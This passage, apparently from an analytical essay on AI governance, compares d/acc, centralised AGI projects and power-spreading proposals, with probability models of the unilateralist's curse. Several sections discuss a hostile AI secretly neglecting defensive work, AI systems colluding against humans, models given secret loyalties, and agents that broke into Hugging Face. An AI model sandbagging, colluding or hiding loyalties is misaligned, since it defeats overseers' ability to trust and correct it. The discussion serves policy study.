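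AI safety researchers made the argument that troubled Buterin most. They said better buildings and vaccines might be a good plan for the next fifty years, but AGI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, people would have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up good work. Buterin admits his first essay offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

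Buterin's first choice of regulation is legal liability. Users, companies that offer AI as a service and developers could all have to pay for damage. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose machines could make a pathogen would then have a strong financial reason to secure them. Liability would fit well with d/acc, because it would push organizations all over the world to build defences without telling them how. But militaries are largely immune to lawsuits, and he thinks they are the most likely to cause an AI disaster.

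If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years. Manufacturers would put a security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so no one could practically keep one data centre running while shutting down the others. Inspectors could make random checks.

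Buterin argues that the mechanism would do little harm to developers until someone used it. He prefers it to a legal order because governments would be tempted to exempt their own armed forces. He also contrasts its limit, which would apply to everyone equally, with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization.

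This is central control, but over a single decision. The three bodies could not choose which laboratories keep working, inspect their research or use the computers. They would have much less power than the managers of MacAskill's international project, who would decide what the most capable AI in the world does. They would also have less discretion than the American and Chinese governments under Plan A, which includes a capability ceiling and inspections.

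The three bodies would still have considerable power, because all three must sign and any one could shut down nearly all industrial AI by refusing. That would make industrial AI easy to stop in an emergency, but it would also let one body threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. Someone would have to compel every manufacturer to include the chip and give inspectors access, and a country that made its own hardware could leave the chip out. Buterin's scheme therefore needs agreement among much the same governments as Plan A, although they would have to agree on less.

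A cut of this kind also could not favour protective research over dangerous research, because a data centre designing vaccines would stop along with one designing viruses. Buterin expects the benefit to come from work that depends less on computing, such as fitting air filters and replacing insecure equipment, which would slow less than AI. He thinks a year in which society treats the danger as a wartime emergency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent effort. But the cut would make society safer only if people used the year well.

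Buterin calls both liability and the hardware pause temporary stopgaps, because whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. Even so, by accepting them he makes d/acc's answer to the centralizers depend on how much time there is. Defenders with decades to prepare may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive just by speeding up their own work, but if there are only a few years, Buterin also wants somebody to be able to hold everyone back.

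### Keeping others close to the leader

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, the AI systems built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and by its Chinese rival merge into a single system, Consensus-1, which is hostile to humans. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens, which it then triggers with a chemical spray.

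Buterin replied that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

He says this requires three things. Local authorities must run their own physical security, with systems that Consensus-1 does not control. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable those systems by hacking. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares. He thinks software developers with strong AI could eventually find almost all the serious flaws in critical code before they release it, though if only an attacker had such an AI, the attacker would find many flaws first. To protect people against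 persuasion, he wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If there isn't time to give these to everyone, giving them to politicians, civil servants and others who make the important decisions might be enough.

All three conditions fail if one actor gets far ahead. Buterin therefore wants technology to spread widely enough that nobody falls too far behind the leader, and he thinks blanket hostility to open weights makes the world more dangerous. He also supports public AI projects, so that those who run essential infrastructure have the tools to act quickly. But he does not think open publication justifies advancing frontier capabilities faster, and he would still prefer to delay superintelligence, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

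Companies with a valuable lead have little reason to give it away. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin discussed mandatory diffusion, under which rules would oblige holders of advanced technology to share it or let others build on it. Such rules need an authority to enforce them, as the emergency cut does, but they are meant to spread control of technology rather than concentrate it. Unlike voluntary sharing of defences, they also risk spreading harmful capabilities. A rule that narrows the gap between the leader and everyone else will spread a general-purpose automated researcher along with the vaccines it could design, unless the rule distinguishes between harmful and useful capabilities.

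### Whether the leading AI would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) posted Buterin's reply to the forum LessWrong with his own comments. He agreed with much of it, including the worry about building a single dominant AI and the view that hostility to open weights was becoming riskier. He also accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick victory in the AI 2027 scenario.

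His main objection was that, by the time the defences were needed, the leading AI systems would be the ones developing them. He expected the companies with the best AI to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. If the remaining systems were all hostile, they could neglect any protective technology that might stop them, or build it badly. Buterin's loyal personal AI would not exist either, because in that ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

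Kokotajlo also doubted that a trustworthy AI could catch up. He feared that a six-month lead would be decisive, because the stronger system could think of an attack that its rival had missed or find a way to undermine the rival's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay that company by more than three months.

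Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought a lag of six months would be fine, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. He thought Buterin's argument should make people less worried about only one laboratory learning to make AI safe, since that laboratory's systems could help protect everyone else. He counted this as a reason against merging all the work into a single project, because if that project failed to make its AI safe, there would be no second AI to build the defences.

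Slow construction helps defenders more against some attacks than others. A hostile AI that needs factories and a robot army would need years to build them, in view of its rivals. Hacking needs very little construction, and releasing a pathogen needs much less than an army does, while the defenders may have to refit millions of buildings. Davidson's argument therefore applies better to a military takeover than to the pathogens in the scenario. But Kokotajlo pointed out that surviving the pathogens would not be enough. Even if France could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers, it would still have to defeat the armies of robots and drones the hostile AI had built in the United States and China.

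The two also disagreed about whether people would notice sabotage. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make a separate list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He doubted that a company would make this much effort and was unsure how much it would help.

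Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. He said that if its leaders cared strongly about preventing concentrated power, they would be spending money on better corporate governance, yet outsiders do not agree that their failure to do so proves bad intentions. Similarly, an AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that employees have more influence over their own AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would differ if the whole company wanted the defences and distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it.

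Davidson's test would probably work better now than later. The two rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that human researchers still have better judgment than AI agents about which ideas are worth pursuing, so experts could recognize a suspicious omission. Once AI systems think of defences that no expert would have considered, the experts' list will be much less useful for spotting omissions. Defenders therefore have a reason to start the research while people can still check it.

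Spreading AI among many companies may not produce many independent systems. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of leading companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Finnveden worried that several hostile AI systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, and that people could use legal institutions to make such offers credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could still judge which AI was telling the truth once the systems were far more intelligent than humans. Davidson accepted that people might not become good enough at making deals, even though superintelligent systems would.

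AI systems can find ways to communicate, as the OpenAI agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. However, those agents belonged to one company and were working on similar tasks, so the incident does not show that the AI systems of rival companies would cooperate against people.

### Why people have not already built the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligence, joined the discussion before reading Buterin's essay. He was addressing anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI as long as progress is gradual. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions some develop during long conversations with chatbots. He added that even after Covid, governments had neither shut down gain-of-function research nor invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

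In his first essay, Buterin argues that people have to deliberately choose the right technologies, including defences, because chasing profit will not lead to them. His examples of success include countries agreeing to protect the ozone layer, many cities cleaning up their air, and governments and companies paying for better solar panels because of decades of concern about the climate.

But in all of these cases, the effort came after people could see the damage. They are good evidence that societies can repair a harm once they decide to, but much weaker evidence that societies will pay to prevent one that has not happened yet. Societies could act late on smog and still save many lives, but most of the protection against a pathogen that could kill billions after one release has to be in place beforehand. Yudkowsky's question suggests that technology and computing power will not be enough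 without money and political will, though it does not show that building such protection in advance is impossible.

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who would build the defences, when, and how the hostile AI would fail to stop them. He predicted that writing it would expose problems with the timing. For instance, perhaps nobody could build an AI adviser that can resist superhuman persuasion until 2028, when the leading AI could already be working against whoever tried.

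Kokotajlo also rejected Buterin's general preference to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. He thought people should decide case by case. For example, police catch murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thought the most powerful systems had to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones were not. He wanted international coordination to govern AGI, and he compared this arrangement to the UN Security Council rather than to a single dominant power.

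### Whether to steer at all

Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic and writes as "Beff Jezos", objects to d/acc from the other direction. He is a leading advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favours the fastest possible technological progress. He debated Buterin in March 2026 on a podcast by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm a16z, which broadcast the debate again in April. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) sums up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) describes the debate as being about whether people can or should steer AI progress.

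Someone could doubt that anybody knows enough to pick the right technologies, or that anybody should have the power to try. Verdon does not seem to reject all intervention. In an earlier debate, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy pressed him on the need for policy and better institutions. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* paraphrases Verdon as replying that people should work on both, but that it was "far too early".

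Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc. He thinks American regulators are much too slow to approve drugs, and that medical ethics gives too little weight to people who die while waiting for a treatment. He also admits that it can be hard to tell whether a technology favours attack or defence, and that the answer may change over time. He compares this to defining freedom, which remains a useful idea despite unclear cases.

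He disagrees with e/acc about weapons, arguing that enthusiasm for military technology depends on believing that the strongest country is, and will remain, reliably on the right side. Waiting until the need for policy is obvious is worse for defence than for most things, because filters and vaccine factories take years to build. If nobody steers research, it will probably go towards whatever is most profitable or easiest to automate.

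## The case for spreading power first

Power distributors believe the greatest danger of automated research is that a few people will use it to rule everyone else. To prevent this, they would accept less safety, or less control over which technologies come first. Buterin also wants to spread power, but he would support an emergency cut in the world's computing power if milder measures failed. A committed power distributor would worry more about the three bodies able to impose that cut. A power distributor might even risk facing an engineered virus without a vaccine if the only way to get the vaccine first were to put one authority in charge of everyone's research.

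One reason to rank the dangers this way is that people have recovered from plagues and wars, while a dictatorship that runs on AI might never end. Past dictators grew old, lost wars, or lost the loyalty of their soldiers and officials. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from disloyalty. But extinction is permanent too, so the ranking also depends on how likely each outcome is.

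### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project to build AGI with several competing ones. They consider the main effects of a merger, without assuming that preventing rule by a few matters more than anything else, and tentatively oppose it. They call the paper a rough research note.

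Competition between Western companies can push them to neglect safety, and a merger would end it. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems, because teams within one project can still race each other and governments could regulate separate companies. Competition can also make companies more careful, since it gives them reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research to appear responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

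The effect on the race with China could go either way. A country with a long lead can slow down later without falling behind, so if pooling the West's computing power sped up the American project, it might reduce the pressure to race. But China might pool its own computing power in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project, and fewer teams would be trying new ideas. China might also try to obstruct it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause when pausing mattered most. This is a problem for MacAskill's plan, because a lead provides extra time only if those who have it are willing to slow down and let it shrink.

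Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though they don't know by how much. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing inside it. The rest of the world would probably have worse access to AI, because companies that compete for customers have to sell good products soon and cheaply, while a monopoly can keep its best systems to itself. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited attention and could become much more involved in one project than in each of several. The project would then gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would be less able to restrain each other.

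Careful design could reduce these effects, such as by legally barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies, and by having private companies compete to sell its models. But later leaders could drop such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and had seen no plan that came close to a robust answer. MacAskill later proposed shared switches and divided weights, which are at least an attempt at one.

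The weights must be secure because anyone who steals them also acquires the research capacity. A merger would leave fewer systems to protect, and the single project could spend more on protecting them, probably with the government's help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the separate companies would have been, spies would have more staff and buildings to exploit. Without a merger, the government could still protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

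Hadshar and Davidson distinguish weaker thieves from more capable ones. Better security keeps out the weaker ones, such as criminal groups, but China is among the most capable and would have the strongest reason to try harder. A merger might therefore do more to keep dangerous AI away from small groups than from China.

They find it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power without greatly reducing the other risks. They say they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure more than one project well enough, if regulation fails to restrain the race between companies, if China is unable to speed up in response, or if the risk of AI systems taking over outweighs the risk of people doing so. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend)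 below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and anyone who has since become more worried about losing control of AI has a reason to give the paper's conclusion less weight.

Some people support a merger because they expect one to happen anyway, and would rather design it well from the start. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. They also think governments could use outside oversight or some form of mandatory diffusion to stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

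They expect the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. Both arrangements depend on the same government, which must either manage one project well or regulate several well. A government too incompetent to run an accountable monopoly may also fail to keep competing companies safe.

Their comparison gives no separate weight to choosing the order in which technologies are developed. They count time to pause before superintelligence as a benefit, but they don't ask whether a single project would be more likely to develop vaccines before pathogens. Someone who thinks choosing that order is the main advantage of central control could accept all their other judgments and still prefer a merger.

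### How research capacity becomes power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and weapons designers, the plotters need fewer people.

The leaders of an AI project could keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers. Exclusive access would be easier to maintain without competitors, because nobody else would have similar systems and customers could not switch to a better one. The leaders could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users but really served one person. If a government then adopted the system widely, that person would have agents throughout the state. Automated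 researchers could also pass the loyalty on to the models they build.

Influence could become concentrated even if automation speeds up AI research only modestly. Human employees are expensive and may slow down work that AI systems could do by themselves, so a company could have business reasons to replace or sideline most of its researchers. It would then have fewer people who might notice a bad decision, argue against it or tell a journalist. Secretly altering a major model today would mean getting the change past many colleagues, but in a largely automated laboratory it might require only the consent of a few executives. A government could also take over such a laboratory more easily, because it wouldn't need the staff to keep working.

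Employees use their influence. The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in 2023 had leverage because the company could not operate without them. More recently, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of them. A company that no longer needed its employees could ignore them with less risk.

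Automation doesn't have to reduce oversight, though. For a time, it may make the remaining employees more productive, which would give a company reason to hire more of them. The company could also assign some of its automated researchers to audit the others, but its leaders would decide whether to do this and who received the audits.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the worry from AI companies to the whole economy by comparing AI to oil. Some resource-rich states neglect their citizens because the government gets its money from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies everywhere could have as little interest in ordinary people. In an earlier post with the same title, Drago cites Laine's explanation that modern states have treated people better because, since the industrial revolution, they have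 needed efficient markets and good education to compete.

Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee, for $10,000 a year. Most companies would begin by hiring fewer graduates. As the systems improved, companies would lay off junior staff and then managers, until only the top executives remained. Any that held back would lose to competitors that didn't. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and high costs could slow this down, and that prestige or personal skills may protect some senior jobs.

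The comparison with oil shows that a government can have weak incentives to care for its people, but not that it must neglect them. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This supports Drago and Laine's advice to strengthen institutions before governments stop needing workers.

Their mechanism could also operate with any number of AI companies. Ten competing companies that need no workers would give people little more bargaining power than one. Preventing a monopoly is therefore only a small part of what Drago and Laine want. They would also protect society against AI catastrophes and make institutions more accountable to ordinary people. They would spread AI that helps people work before AI can replace them, and eventually AI that answers to each individual user. The programme overlaps with d/acc, but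 its defences are meant partly to remove the security threats that lead people to demand central control.

### What to spread, and to whom

People who agree that power should be spread disagree about whether that means frontier research, finished products, model weights or computing power.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wants to open up frontier research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a few private companies deciding who may study the most capable systems and how. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski's main complaint was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

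He proposes a research commons, supported by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest companies, but thinks having fewer resources could push researchers towards methods those companies have overlooked. He also argues that safety depends on finding and correcting mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that more independent researchers would find more of them.

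This proposal would create independent experts without giving every member of the public a dangerous model. Somebody would still have to decide which researchers to admit, but it wouldn't have to be the companies whose models they examine. The comparison with aviation doesn't extend to a mistake that kills everyone, because plane crashes killed hundreds of people at most and left investigators alive to learn from them.

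Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, argues for much wider access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. A person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win bad cases, but courts would be fairer if everyone had one. He wants everyone to have an AI agent that pursues their own goals, so that people and their agents can restrain one another. In his view, the most dangerous thing a leading company could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself.

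Zuckerberg sees a risk that a self-improving AI system could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and then outweigh everyone else while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta, other frontier companies and cloud providers build enough capacity to compete in self-improvement while using most of it for people's individual goals.

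That would leave the computing power with a small number of companies. In the post *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, compares Meta's offer to giving everyone "a terminal connected to the king's computer". Zuckerberg promises free access for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Daly points out that an auction gives scarce computing power to whoever can pay most, so one person might get help with recipes while a wealthy company searches for new drugs. Zuckerberg also says that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria for releasing models, but he holds a majority of the votes that elect those directors.

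The essay's proposals suit Meta's business. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists faster approval of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Distillation would help Meta learn from its competitors' models. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic's lead. Both companies' principles fit their commercial interests, so the arguments need to be judged separately from the people making them.

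Meta's own record on openness is mixed. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta had spent about a year turning towards proprietary models before it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on the day the essay came out. It also plans to publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if Meta changes its mind again, but those who use Meta's agents as a service would depend on its continued goodwill.

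Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic Inequality* why access alone is a poor measure of power. They measure inequality in AI agents by whether people have one (availability), how capable and reliable it is (quality), and how many they can run (quantity). Each advantage multiplies the others. A team of agents might run millions of drug simulations in parallel, which would take a single agent too long to be useful. People also differ in how well they can direct the agents they have.

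The number of agents an organization can run could matter most for its research capacity. Many small organizations could afford an agent like those in the NeurIPS test, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a frontier company could eventually run millions. Even if everyone in the world had access to the same model, that company would still decide most of what gets researched.

Sharp and colleagues conclude that neither open nor proprietary release guarantees a fair distribution. A proprietary service is easy to use but makes people dependent on its owner. Open weights remove that dependence mainly for those with enough hardware and expertise to run them well. One possible remedy is a guaranteed minimum of AI assistance for every citizen, which they call "universal basic agency". They also warn that forcing companies to share out computing power could take it from large projects that benefit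 society. A very large vaccine programme, for instance, might need more of it in one place than an equal distribution would allow.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more concerned with how society copes once many people have AI. They prefer resilience to non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in few hands. As models of a given capability become cheaper to build, non-proliferation gets harder to enforce, and a society that relies on it may be badly prepared when it fails. They would put more effort into defenses that work no matter who has the model, such as email systems that catch fraudulent messages. In practice this is close to d/acc, but they reach it by treating AI as an ordinary technology that will spread through society gradually, and they reject drastic measures designed for sudden superintelligence.

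### The power to destroy

Spreading research capacity also gives more people the power to destroy. A model that helps everyone do biology will also help the few people who, as Bostrom warns, would use it to start a pandemic. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack, which society could not correct by trial and error.

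Zuckerberg's answer is better for cyberattacks. He argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and that open software becomes more secure because many people can find and fix its flaws. The attack on Hugging Face supports his case, because restrictions meant to stop attackers got in the victim's way. The Indian Express reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus treated its records as potentially malicious, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

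However, the example is about investigating an attack and doesn't show that open weights make attacks rarer. A company could also lift the restriction for identified victims without publishing its model. And even if defenders have more computing power overall, that may not be enough, because, as Daly notes, attackers choose the time and target while defenders have to protect everything all the time.

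Zuckerberg accepts that defenders sometimes need a head start. He proposes that companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He opposes delaying releases by even a month if America could lose its lead as a result, but he allows for more time when the lead is longer.

Zuckerberg says there are few precedents for judging the risk in biology. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious harm, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change the strategy if harmful examples appear. But the first example could be a pandemic. The good record so far may also be due in large part to the skill such work requires, which automated researchers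 could supply. Controlling materials is his stronger suggestion, because it can still stop someone who already has the knowledge.

A better reply for power distributors is that they don't have to give everyone access to everything. Under Hadshar and Davidson's proposal for several projects, each project would keep its weights secure, and training much more capable models could still require a central body's approval. People could buy most AI services from competing companies, independent researchers could examine the models, and nobody would need to publish a system that can design pathogens. The objection is therefore very strong against open weights for the most dangerous models, but much weaker against having several builders instead of one.

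Power distributors can add that central control would leave the power to destroy with the people in charge, and fewer others would be able to stop them. A dictator could use automated researchers to develop a pathogen and its vaccine, then give the vaccine only to supporters, and no independent laboratory could make it for everyone else.

The remaining disagreement is about how much safety to give up. Suppose, for illustration, that a single project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misused AI from 5 to 3 per cent, but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 2 to 6 per cent. Because it would add twice as much risk as it removed, someone who thinks the dictatorship would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe should prefer several projects. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would mean extinction, and would be ten times worse than dictatorship, should prefer one. Nobody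 has reliable figures for these risks, and Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled the trade-off.

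## Whether ordering needs few actors, and whether there will be few

Safety and the wide distribution of power conflict only if concentrating research capacity makes it easier to develop defences first. Centralizers think it does, because if many people can do dangerous research, somebody eventually will. But many people can also finish a defence sooner than a few can. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much of the defensive work can be divided among many people. The question also matters much less if capable AI models are already spreading too fast for anyone to keep research capacity concentrated.

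### The most optimistic actor decides

Restraint can fail even among people who all want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

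The unilateralist's curse arises when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own fallible judgment of whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, a single actor who overestimates its value can still take it, even if most of the others hold back. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

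Suppose the true value of the step is V, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, each actor wrongly thinks the step worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N independent actors takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is then about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty.

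Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, an actor could take a risky step only if its estimated value were well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The actors don't need to communicate to follow this rule, but they need to know roughly how many others are in the same position.

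People rarely have such precise numbers, so the paper also suggests that they share information, vote, or defer to laws and customs. If five actors with the 16 per cent error rate each decided alone, at least one would take the harmful step 58 per cent of the time. If they voted, a majority would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time.

The curse is therefore a reason to make such decisions jointly, which many actors can do. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. However, the microbiologists belonged to one profession and had to wait less than a year. People who rent automated researchers may not answer to any profession or know who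 else is considering the same experiment. Deferring to national law doesn't ensure a joint decision either, because the country that views the research most favourably can allow it.

The curse also applies when any one of several actors can block something useful. Buterin's emergency cut would let each of three international bodies shut down most industrial AI by withholding a signature. If each had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging a shutdown necessary, at least one would do so 40 per cent of the time. MacAskill's rule that six of nine founding members must agree to major decisions is less sensitive to one member's error, although the United States alone could still block a decision.

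Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with his security clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes up their concession about history.

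The mavericks' record is also a poor guide to research that nobody can undo. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The release of a pathogen that spreads between people would be even harder to undo.

### When the same actors also build the defence

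The unilateralist's curse concerns a single decision, but putting a defence first requires actors to refrain from dangerous research month after month until the defence is ready. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the number of actors affects their chances of doing so.

Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of doing the dangerous research in any given month. The chance that none of them does it in T months is (1 − p)^(N × T). If p is 1 per cent and the defence takes a year to develop, the defence comes first 89 per cent of the time with one actor, 70 per cent with three, and less than 3 per cent with thirty.

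The calculation so far counts the actors only as threats. Suppose they also work on the defence, which takes w actor-months that they can divide perfectly among themselves. Then T = w/N. Doubling the number of actors doubles the risk in each month but halves the number of months, so N cancels out and the chance of success is (1 − p)^w. If w is 10, the defence comes first 90 per cent of the time with either 3 actors or 300.

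Some work takes a fixed time no matter how many people join in. If m is the number of months that extra researchers cannot remove, then T = m + w/N, and the chance that the defence comes first is (1 − p)^(m × N + w). Each new actor adds m months of risk that sharing the work cannot offset.

| Actors | Chance with no fixed delay | Chance with m = 0.1 (about three days) | Chance with m = 2 | Months to finish when m = 2 |
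|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 85% | 5.3 |
| 30 | 90% | 88% | 49% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 90% | 67% | 0.2% | 2.0 |

If the defence has a two-month delay, three hundred actors finish it in less than half the time that three would need, but the dangerous research almost certainly happens first. In this calculation, wide access prevents ordering only where the defence has a delay that more actors cannot remove.

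The longer that delay, the fewer actors there can be if the defence is to have a good chance of finishing first. At 1 per cent a month, that chance is roughly even with thirty actors and a fixed delay of two months, or with five actors and a delay of a year. If the delay is ten years, even a monopolist has only a 27 per cent chance of finishing first. Concentration would not make such a slow defence likely to succeed unless the monopolist were also much more careful than the calculation assumes.

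Reducing the risk from each actor can have the same effect as reducing the number of actors. With three hundred actors and a two-month delay, the chance of success returns to 85 per cent if each actor's monthly probability falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,800. That is a demanding standard, but a government could pursue it without closing most of the laboratories.

The fixed delay matters only to the extent that it is longer for the defence than for the weapon. If the dangerous research also takes at least two months, and everyone starts together, nobody can finish it during the defenders' fixed two months. The chance then goes back to 90 per cent for any number of actors.

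The calculation also treats the actors as independent, although one laboratory's success may prompt others to copy it, and the threat of retaliation may deter them. If all three hundred rent the same AI model and it reliably refuses the dangerous work, they behave more like one actor. An actor who does the research may also never release a weapon, so going ahead does not necessarily cause a disaster.

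Unequal capacity makes the biggest difference. Suppose only three of the three hundred actors have full research capacity and each of the others has a hundredth as much. Even with no fixed delay, the defence now takes 1.7 months. If each small actor is also a hundred times less likely to do the dangerous research, the defence still comes first 90 per cent of the time. But if the dangerous project needs so little capacity that small actors are as likely to do it as large ones, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Each small actor then adds as much danger as a large one but only a hundredth as much to the defence, so wide access can defeat ordering even without a fixed delay.

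### Steps that have to happen in sequence

Even a company with millions of automated researchers is unlikely to be able to reduce every delay to almost nothing, for reasons Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

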